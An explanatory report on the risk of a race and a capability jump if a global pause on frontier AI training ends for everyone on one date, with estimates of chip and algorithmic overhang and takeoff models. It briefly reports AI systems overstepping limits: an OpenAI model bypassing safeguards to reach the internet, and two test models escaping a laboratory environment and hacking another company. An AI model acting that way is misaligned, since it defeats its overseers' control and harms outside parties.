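# Ending a global pause on frontier AI training everywhere at once: the risk of a race and a sudden jump in capability

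## What it means for a training pause to end everywhere at once

A training pause is an agreed and verified halt to frontier training, which is training that aims to produce AI models more capable than any that exist. It ends everywhere at once if it lifts for all parties on the same date and on the same terms. For example, if a two-year pause binding every state able to train such models ended this way, all their laboratories could begin training at full scale the next day, using whatever chips, data centres and methods they had gathered during the pause.

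The worry about ending a pause everywhere at once is that laboratories would race to use two years of stored-up capacity, and that AI would improve faster in the months after the pause than it had before. No global pause is in force as of December 2026, so this worry can't be checked against a real case. But anyone who drafts an agreement has to decide how the pause ends, and a single date for everybody is an obvious candidate because it is simple and looks even-handed.

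### What a pause stops and what continues

To train a model, developers pass data through it and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains. Running the finished model for users is a separate activity called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means either the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI or the amount of calculation they perform.

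Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A hundred thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit in FLOP appeals to treaty drafters because an inspector who knows the number and type of chips and the running time can estimate the total.

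A training pause does not restrict inference. Rodriguez (2026) points out in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that governments could stop companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today. Businesses could keep finding uses for these models, and researchers could keep studying them. AI companies would therefore keep their customers, and with them a reason to keep buying chips. Most of those chips could also be used for training, unless the agreement covers hardware.

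Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Rodriguez compares a limit on compute to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a model rivalling the best American ones, reportedly after training it with a fraction of the compute. Researchers can look for such gains in small experiments, which a ban on large training runs would not prevent. An agreement could also try to restrict this research. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose a much more intrusive check than counting chips, in which American and Chinese inspectors would be placed inside each other's laboratories, with access to work logs and code, to enforce limits on AI systems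 that do AI research by themselves.

Effective compute puts the two kinds of growth into one number. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some base date:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from methods

Suppose, for example, that during the pause the compute a laboratory could put into its largest training run grows fourfold and training methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute would then have grown twelvefold, while the strongest model would be no more capable than before. The overhang is the gap between the training actors could do with the resources and methods they have and the training the rules allow.

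### The starting-gun argument as four claims

People often state the argument in one breath, as if a long pause obviously led to a dangerous jump. It takes four claims to get there:

1. Resources build up during the pause.
2. Laboratories can put those resources to use quickly once it ends.
3. Rivals will do so because the others can.
4. The resulting speed of progress is dangerous.

The argument needs all four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. Each claim is also a matter of degree, so a small build-up followed by a slow restart might fit the wording of the argument but pose little risk.

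Whether resources build up depends on the terms of the agreement and on what investors expect. A company that thinks governments will extend the halt has less reason to buy hardware it may never train on. There is a small piece of direct evidence about methods. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and UA.News reports that it left smaller-scale research running. The company says this research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. A two-year halt gives such research far longer to accumulate, but researchers can't test their ideas in large runs during that time.

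Laboratories could not turn their stock of chips into new models as soon as the pause ended. Many of the chips would be busy serving customers, methods that worked on small models might fail on large ones, and pretraining itself takes time. If laboratories needed a year or more to finish a new system, much of the jump in capability would spread out by itself. But if everyone knew the end date two years ahead, they could clean the data, write the code and reserve the cluster before the pause ended.

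Laboratories would probably resume training even without competitors, since better models earn money. The starting-gun argument depends on the narrower claim that they would resume sooner, at larger scale or with fewer safety tests because competitors may do the same. Rodriguez gives reasons to expect this. A company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to those that don't, and in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She adds that the pressure should grow as AI takes over AI research. A laboratory that pauses for a month today loses about a month's lead, but it could lose several months' lead to a rival whose AI does all the research, with thousands of copies working around the clock.

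Companies will sometimes give up weeks for safety, though, as two cases from 2026 show. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, and said that doing so hurt its competitive position. Anthropic began its six-week delay without waiting for a rival to match it. These cases are weak grounds for predicting what companies would do on the day a two-year halt ends, when they would have far more to gain by moving first.

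The last claim, that speed is dangerous, assumes that safety work needs time with each generation of models. If laboratories used the pause to learn how to test and control their systems, the same jump would be less dangerous than without the pause. It is uncertain how well those lessons would apply to the new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared using the models of 2023 to study the alignment risks of advanced AI (the risks that a model won't act as its developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a large enough jump could leave safety researchers with two years of findings about models unlike the new ones.

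### From "hardware overhang" to the debate about pausing

The term "overhang" is older than the proposals for a pause and originally had nothing to do with regulation. The entry *Computing Overhang* on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, describes a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Human-level AI might then need only a small fraction of the available hardware, and people could copy it onto a vast number of machines. The entry cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". As a commenter recalls in the thread *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "hardware overhang" in discussing whether the rise of machine intelligence would be sudden or gradual. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation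 in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives, so that as soon as there is one such system, there are probably many.

In all of these, the hardware needed to *run* a new system exists before the system is invented. The debate about pausing needs a different sense, in which the hardware could already *train* a stronger system but nobody is permitted to use it that way. The two are easy to mix up. The title of the LessWrong thread proposes that people stop using the phrase, and the commenter suggests distinguishing an overhang that exists before anyone builds human-level AI from one that exists afterwards. A simultaneous end to the pause could produce both kinds, since chips that have just trained a stronger model can then run copies of it.

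A pause became a subject of public debate in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". The letter set a minimum length but no end date, and Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett were among the critics who later asked what would happen after the pause. Amodei objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time.

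By late 2026, the plans in circulation included AI 2040: Plan A, a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years. The hardwired pause would replace training-capable chips with chips that can only run existing models. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of its proposers, explains the plan.

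### Where things stand in December 2026

The political opening came on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

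The open letter asked for the ability to slow frontier AI development, but left open when to use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who counted 1,224 signatures a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this explains why so many people signed, since they could do so without believing that the time to slow down had come. Some signed despite serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

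OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The third included a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this limit with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and rated it as barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Altman wrote that he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

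None of this is support for a pause. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on who takes part in the pause. Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He reads the objection about authoritarian states as aimed at an American pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that bound every relevant party. Amodei's essay does not settle whether he would support that kind of pause, which is the kind considered here.

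Governments have gone less far than the companies. Nautilus reports that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names global competition, the profit motive and President Trump's resistance as the main obstacles to coordinated pacing. Washington has taken steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing, which would help manage accidents but would not limit training. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may push a bill through, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the White House to be unreceptive. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers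 Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). A permanent ban would have no end date to plan for unless a later Congress repealed it.

### A simultaneous end and a simultaneous ramp

"Everyone at once" can describe two different rules. Under a simultaneous end, the limit on training disappears for all parties on the chosen date. Under a simultaneous ramp, all parties still face the same limit after that date, but it rises on a published schedule. Rodriguez describes the basic form of a ramp, in which no company may use more than a certain amount of compute to train a single model, and that ceiling rises only slowly.

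If the ceiling starts at L₀ on the day the ramp begins and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it stands at

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

The laboratory whose largest possible training run grew fourfold during the pause can use all of that capacity on the first day if the pause ends everywhere at once. If a ceiling on run size instead starts at the old maximum and doubles every six months, the laboratory has to wait a year to use it all. The wait is longer if its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime, and the schedule determines the size of its runs until the ceiling reaches its full capacity.

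A ramp that gradually raises a FLOP ceiling from the old maximum would spread out the gain from additional chips, but not the gain from more efficient methods. The ceiling limits the number of operations regardless of how well a laboratory uses them, so if methods had become three times as efficient, the first run at the old maximum would get the full threefold gain. The ramp's designers could compensate by starting lower, at a third of the old maximum in this example, but only if they knew the factor was three.

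They could also define the steps by capability. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on 30 November, with limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. Such limits would cover gains from better methods as well as from more chips, but they require someone to measure the thresholds. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk in September that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

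## Estimating the chips and methods that build up during a pause

Anyone designing a ramp needs to know how much methods have improved. Any other rule for ending a pause requires a similar estimate, because nobody can judge the overhang without knowing roughly how much effective compute has grown.

Analysts can estimate hardware first because it is easier to count than methods. They start with the chips in place on the first day of the pause, add the chips they expect companies to buy, subtract those that will wear out, and work out how much of the total a laboratory could use in one training run. For methods, they take a yearly rate of improvement and adjust it for the experiments that the agreement forbids. They then multiply the growth factors for hardware and methods to get the growth in effective compute.

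### Counting the chips

AI chips differ so much in power that a simple count means little. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, therefore converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. As its *AI Chip Sales* explains, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The measure relies on manufacturers' specifications, so real performance can fall well short of it.

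Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. If a pause had begun then, several million more H100 equivalents would have come online in its first months, even if nobody had ordered another chip.

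How fast the hardware grows depends on what one counts. The table compounds several of Epoch AI's growth rates over two years.

| What grows | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| World stock of AI compute, in 2025 | 3 times | 9 times |
| OpenAI's own computing power, in 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 16 times |
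| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 25 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Power capacity of the largest single site, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 5 times |

The sales figure, from October 2026, is the most recent worldwide figure. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter now doubles about every nine months, after growing sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in orders. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An older Epoch AI estimate, going back to 2022, is growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Sales are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing capacity in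 the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the world's because the company took a larger share of the total. Its share was still only 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. A lab could therefore come out of a pause with much more compute by renting chips that other firms already own. But it can't keep gaining share indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Within five years they use about 80% of it, and after that they can grow no faster than the industry.

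The growth rate of 5 times a year in frontier training compute is too high for projecting an overhang. Epoch AI notes that developers reached it by using more chips at once, using better chips and training for longer. Running time, unlike chips, does not accumulate during a pause.

A pause could also affect the number of chips and their quality differently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with a factor of 1.35 coming from more efficient chips and 1.65 from higher production. If buyers lost interest during a pause, orders would fall first, while designers might keep improving the chips for years.

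Totals can mislead when the chips are scattered, because the largest training runs work best with many chips close together. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the site's power capacity. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips perform more operations per watt. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, which matters when checking whether a site could run all the chips it holds.

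The estimate should cover each party separately. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A large data centre that Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both countries' stocks grew sixfold during a pause, the ratio between them would stay the same, but the absolute gap would be six times as large.

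### Whether companies would keep building

Unmet demand from existing customers could keep the industry building computing capacity for some time, even with no new models expected. In May 2026 demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter.

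The buildup of chips could also slow sharply. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes several feedback loops through which AI progress funds further progress. Better models bring in revenue, and the promise of still better ones attracts investment. A pause weakens these loops. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Investors who stopped expecting stronger models would therefore have an obvious place to cut, though they would have less reason to do so if they expected training to resume soon.

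More efficient serving could lower or raise the number of chips companies need. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that people would keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute during a pause. If each answer needs fewer chips, the same fleet can serve more customers, and some orders for new chips become unnecessary. But cheaper answers may lead to so many new uses that companies need more chips than before.

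The stock of chips would keep growing even if sales stopped growing. Suppose sales have multiplied by 2.5 every year for a long time. When the pause begins, companies are buying chips at a yearly rate equal to about 92% of the installed stock (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92). If they keep buying at that rate for two years, the stock reaches 1 + 2 × 0.92, or about 2.8, times its starting size. The next table compares this case with others, ignoring worn-out chips.

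| What buyers do during a two-year pause | Stock at the end, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Stop buying | 1 |
| Buy the same computing capacity every month | 2.8 |
| Spend the same amount every month, while chips improve by 49% a year per dollar | 3.8 |
| Increase purchases 2.5 times a year | 6.3 |
| Buy enough to double the stock every six months | 16 |

The 49% is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast performance per dollar has improved since 2023. A planner who expects investors to become less enthusiastic but not pull out would estimate a figure of about 3 or 4. Only controls on chip production or a collapse in demand would bring the figure close to 1.

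Chips also wear out, after roughly three to six years by Epoch AI's estimate. Analysts usually ignore this because new chips are added much faster than old ones wear out. Epoch AI found, for instance, that about four years after their introduction, Nvidia's older generations tend to make up less than half of the computing power the company has sold. Wear can't be ignored if a pause stops new purchases, but its effect over two years is still modest. With sales growing by a factor of 2.5 a year before the pause, only 16% of the stock is more than two years old when the pause begins. A two-year pause with no purchases removes that 16% if chips last four years, 40% if they last three, and about 3% if they last six. Wear alone therefore won't eliminate the overhang unless the pause lasts much longer than two years or the agreement also stops production.

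### Turning a serving fleet into a training cluster

Some chips that serve customers cannot be switched to training as soon as a pause ends. A company serves a model by running many separate copies of it, each on a small group of chips, and the groups hardly need to communicate. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about 8. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on a single model and have to exchange results after every step, so a slow connection anywhere can hold up the rest.

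To convert a fleet, a laboratory therefore needs fast links between the groups, storage that can deliver training data fast enough, and software that keeps the run going when chips fail. It also has to take the chips from paying customers or wait for their contracts to run out. Sites built wherever power was available may be too small or too far apart for the largest runs. A company that knows the end date when it orders its hardware can avoid much of this by paying for the better network from the start.

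Hardware may also become more specialised for serving models during a pause. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that work through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Serving models depends heavily on memory and communication between chips, and buyers seem to be getting more of both. Using the growth in serving capacity to measure training capacity would therefore overestimate the build-up.

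Chips set up to serve users can do some kinds of training with little conversion. In reinforcement learning, a stage that usually follows pretraining, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it did. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which these chips can handle because they run the model much as they would for users. The more developers rely on this stage, the larger the share of their chips they can use for training from the first day after the pause ends.

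Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. If OpenAI put a fifth of its fleet into one training run and the chips sustained a third of their peak speed, they would perform on the order of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A fleet 16 times as large would perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP under the same assumptions.

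The fifth and the third are guesses, but this matters less for the overhang because the growth factor compares the end of the pause with its beginning, so both cancel out if they stay the same. They introduce errors if the pause changes them. A laboratory that used a tenth of its fleet for its largest run before the pause, and plans to use a fifth afterwards, has doubled its possible run without buying any chips. Serving customers who have built their businesses around existing models would lower the share.

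### How fast methods improve

The lowest published estimates of algorithmic progress are about 3x a year, others are around 6x, and the highest range from 16x to 60x. Over two years, these rates compound to about 9x, about 36x, and between 256x and 3,600x, so the choice of estimate matters much more than the choice of hardware figure.

Such different estimates often measure different things. An estimate of about 3 means that each year a developer needs about a third as much compute to pretrain a model that predicts text equally well. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) also include improvements in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The figures of 16 to 60 measure how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. Catching up should be cheaper than moving ahead, because a follower can train on a stronger model's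 outputs and already knows that the goal is reachable.

The lower estimates are the better guide for a laboratory that wants to surpass the best existing model on the day a pause ends. The catch-up rate matters for the laboratories behind it. If the agreement allows them to train up to the level of that model, they could use a long pause to reach it, and more laboratories would then start level when the pause ends.

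*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the rate from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. This length, called the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Some of that growth came from more training compute and the rest from better methods, and the two are hard to separate.

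They did so with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share their methods but differ in size and training compute, so differences in their time horizons show the effect of compute alone. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons grew faster than compute alone would explain, and the remaining growth implies that methods improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year. This figure includes post-training and is still close to the estimate of about 3, so post-training probably doesn't explain why other estimates are so much higher.

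The 95% confidence interval, converted from the logarithms they report, runs from about 1.9 to 37 times a year. Two families are also weak evidence for a claim about all frontier models, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution for that reason. A rate of 3 is a reasonable central assumption for planning, but 6 is easily consistent with the evidence.

### How much research depends on large experiments

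All of these rates come from years in which laboratories could run whatever experiments they could afford. To see what a pause might do, Whitfill and colleagues offer a useful starting point. They take an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of training methods and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new gains rises faster as methods improve, and a larger λ means that extra experimental compute speeds up research more.

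If experimental compute grows steadily for long enough, the growth rate of methods settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. That ratio has been estimated at about 0.95 for OpenAI. If a laboratory's experimental compute quadruples every year, its methods should therefore improve by a factor of 4^0.95, or about 3.7, each year, which is close to the measured 3.5. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, because training compute and methods both slow down by the same proportion.

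In this model, the effect of a pause depends on what the agreement does to experimental compute, E. Suppose the efficiency of methods had been tripling each year, and take λ as 1 for simplicity. If experimental compute keeps growing as before, methods become 9 times as efficient in two years. If the agreement freezes experimental compute at its first-day level, they become only about 3 times as efficient, because each new improvement is harder to find and there is no extra compute to compensate. If the agreement cuts experimental compute to a tenth, they become only about 20% more efficient.

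The last result depends on the assumption that research needs only compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and give them about two thirds of the weight. This hardly changes the result for a moderate slowdown, where halving compute growth lowers the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. It makes a large difference for a deep cut in compute. With the same number of researchers and a tenth of the compute, research starts at nearly half its old speed, and methods double in efficiency over two years instead of gaining 20%.

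AI systems that do research would raise the figure further, since the agreement lets laboratories keep using existing models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. The main version of the model assumes that this automated labour cannot keep speeding up progress without more compute. If it can, that version's results are a lower bound, at least if the agreement does not restrict automated research.

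A ban that applied only to the largest runs would leave most research compute untouched. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes about a tenth of what a developer spends on research and training together. A laboratory that moved all of that tenth into experiments would have only about 11% more compute for them. This small gain supports AI Impacts' doubts about the common worry that a laboratory barred from large runs would make much faster progress on methods by turning its attention to them. AI Impacts asks why a laboratory that could do so wouldn't have done it already.

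The size of each experiment matters as well as the total compute used. Some improvements only help in large runs, as AI Impacts notes, and the gain from others changes with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over older designs as runs grew. For example, a new design might be no better than the old one at 10^22 FLOP, but its advantage might grow by a factor of 1.3 with every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers working under a cap of 10^25 FLOP would measure an advantage of 2.2 times. At 10^27 FLOP it would be 3.7 times, but they could not measure that directly until the pause ended.

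Limiting the size of training runs can raise or lower the estimate. Results from small runs could understate a design that improves with scale, but a design that looks good in small runs can also fail in large ones. If much of past progress came from methods that helped because runs kept growing, then freezing the size of runs also freezes that part of progress, and a rate of 3 times a year is too high for the pause. AI Impacts also expects a 10^28 FLOP run to go better if the laboratory did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, and a pause prevents that earlier run.

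### What laboratories could store up under a cap

Training data is the easiest thing to stockpile. AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate data during a pause to train on later, even if the rules reserved all their chips for outside customers. An outside firm could use a company's models to produce worked solutions, filter them and sell them back to the company. Ordinary use also produces data, since every conversation contains information about what people ask for and where the model goes wrong. The group suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data saved from customer use.

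Laboratories could also build reinforcement learning environments, such as simulated offices or software projects with automatic scoring. This is mostly programming and needs little compute until training starts. After two years, a laboratory might have thousands of environments ready, along with a list of untested designs ranked by promise.

Adding all of this to a rate of 3 or 6 times a year would count some gains twice, because benchmark-based estimates come from models that already benefited from better data and environments. The stockpile needs a separate estimate only if the pause makes it grow faster than before, perhaps because staff who used to manage large runs now have time to prepare data. Other improvements don't add to the stockpile, such as better software around an existing model, which makes it more capable immediately and so benefits users during the pause.

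Inspectors would find better training methods much harder to count than chips. A large data centre is visible from the air and needs a power line, and analysts can check chip sales against company accounts and customs records. A better training method may be a few pages of code that only a handful of people have seen. Its owner has good reason to hide it from rivals, and perhaps from a regulator who would lower everybody's ceiling after learning of it.

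A pause also removes the usual evidence of algorithmic progress. Researchers estimate that progress by comparing new models with old ones and working out how much of the improvement came from compute. Without new frontier models, they could still measure efficiency in the small models that the agreement permits, but the results might not hold at larger scale. Compulsory publication of research, which AI Futures Project recommends for an international agreement, would give them more evidence if laboratories complied.

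### A worked example

Take a two-year pause during which a laboratory's hardware doubles every six months and its methods improve 3 times a year. Four doublings make 16, and two years of better methods make 9:

16 × 9 = 144

Effective compute is up 144 times. Now let both growth rates fall by half. Hardware doubles once a year and grows 4 times, while methods gain a factor of 3 over the two years:

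4 × 3 = 12

Because growth compounds, halving the growth rates reduces the build-up to its square root, from 144-fold to 12-fold. Before the pause, effective compute in this example grew 12-fold a year (4-fold from hardware times 3-fold from methods). A 144-fold build-up therefore equals two years of growth at the old rate, and a 12-fold build-up equals one year.

Halving both rates together makes sense because, in Whitfill and colleagues' model, slower growth in compute also slows research. The original assumption that hardware doubles every six months is on the high side. It matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, but worldwide sales of computing capacity now double about every nine months, or grow about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, hardware grows 6.3 times in two years and effective compute grows 56 times.

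The table shows the results for other combinations over two years. Methods improve by a factor of 3 if progress runs at half the usual rate or experimental compute is frozen, by a factor of 9 at the usual rate, and by a factor of 36 if the higher estimate of 6 times a year is right.

| Growth in hardware | Methods gain 3 times | Methods gain 9 times | Methods gain 36 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (purchases stay flat) | 8 | 25 | 101 |
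| 4 times (doubling every year) | 12 | 36 | 144 |
| 6.3 times (purchases grow 2.5 times a year) | 19 | 56 | 225 |
| 16 times (doubling every six months) | 48 | 144 | 576 |

An agreement that lets companies buy as many chips as they like but freezes experimental compute would fall in the bottom left corner, at 48. These figures assume that a laboratory can put the same share of its fleet into one run as before the pause. If it doubles that share, every number in its row doubles. The figures measure effective compute, not capability, which rises much more slowly.

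As the pause goes on, inspectors can replace the forecast of chips with an actual count, but the estimate for methods may stay nearly as uncertain as it was at the start. If planners know only that methods have become between 3 and 36 times more efficient, they can stay safe across that range by starting the ramp at a thirty-sixth of the old compute maximum. But if the true gain is 3, the first permitted runs will have only a twelfth of the effective compute that laboratories used before the pause.

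## Forecasting how large and how fast the jump would be

Growth in effective compute determines the most that laboratories could attempt on the day a pause ends. To forecast the jump, a planner also needs to know how much capability the extra compute would add and how many months laboratories would take to produce new models with it.

### Resuming or catching up

AI Impacts starts from two deliberately simple models. In the resumption model, progress continues at its old rate after the pause, so a two-year pause makes every later AI model two years late and no jump follows. In the catch-up model, once laboratories may train again, they return to the curve they would have followed without the pause, making two years of progress in however long catching up takes. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

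Which model is more accurate depends on what keeps laboratories from building a much stronger AI today. If they mainly lack chips, chips stockpiled during the pause would let them catch up. If they need to build each generation to learn how to build the next, they would have to go through the missing generations after the pause, and resumption is the better description.

AI Impacts suggests telling the two apart by asking how much weaker a model trained with GPT-4's compute would have been in 2018. If methods improved threefold a year between then and GPT-4's release in 2023, the 2018 run would have matched one that used 2023 methods and about 1/240 of the compute (3^5 is 243). A 2018 laboratory with enough chips would therefore still have fallen far short of GPT-4. This favours the resumption model if the pause stops work on methods, but it is little evidence against catching up if methods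 keep improving at their usual rate.

The same question arises about money. At one extreme, a laboratory with enough money can convert it straight into compute and capability. At the other, spending on a run far larger than any before it is almost worthless. Planners could check whether laboratories that were behind and suddenly got much more compute went straight to the frontier. They could also check how accurately developers predicted the performance of their largest models from small ones before the pause, since a laboratory that can do this reliably has less need to train models of the sizes in between.

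During a pause, laboratories also go without the stronger AI models that would have attracted researchers, produced useful data and helped with research. Chips can't replace these benefits. AI Impacts concludes that a full return to the old curve is less realistic than the simple catch-up model implies.

### Gan's equation for the pace of capability

Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts a number on the middle ground. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Capability, written F, is an index that rises from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. Its pace is

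dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^(1/2)

- K is the laboratory's installed compute. It doubles every six months, including during a pause.
- x is the share of that compute spent on capability research. At full speed it is one half, while customers get 45% and safety research 5%.
- The power of one half means that extra research compute has diminishing returns. As Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains, a laboratory with four times the research compute advances only twice as fast at a given capability.
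- φ(F) is research productivity, meaning how much progress a given amount of research compute brings when the laboratory's best AI has capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI is better at AI research.

Without a pause, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which alone makes research about 2.8 times as fast (the square root of eight). Combined with the tenfold gain in productivity, this makes research about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Most of the progress therefore comes late, with the index taking about 15 months to reach one half and only about 3 more to reach 1.

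During a pause, F stays constant while K keeps growing. Compute quadruples in a year, so each year of pause doubles the laboratory's pace when it restarts. A 12-month pause shortens the 18-month takeoff period by less than half, leaving it longer than nine months. This is because a laboratory that never paused also speeds up as its compute grows over the 18 months, and a shorter takeoff period leaves less time for that growth.

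Gan derives a formula that takes this into account. After a pause of *d* months, the takeoff period lasts

T(d) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(18γ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, (x × K)^(1/2). Since this capacity doubles every 12 months, γ is ln 2 / 12, and the formula simplifies to

T(d) = 12 × log₂[1 + 1.828 × 2^(−d/12)]

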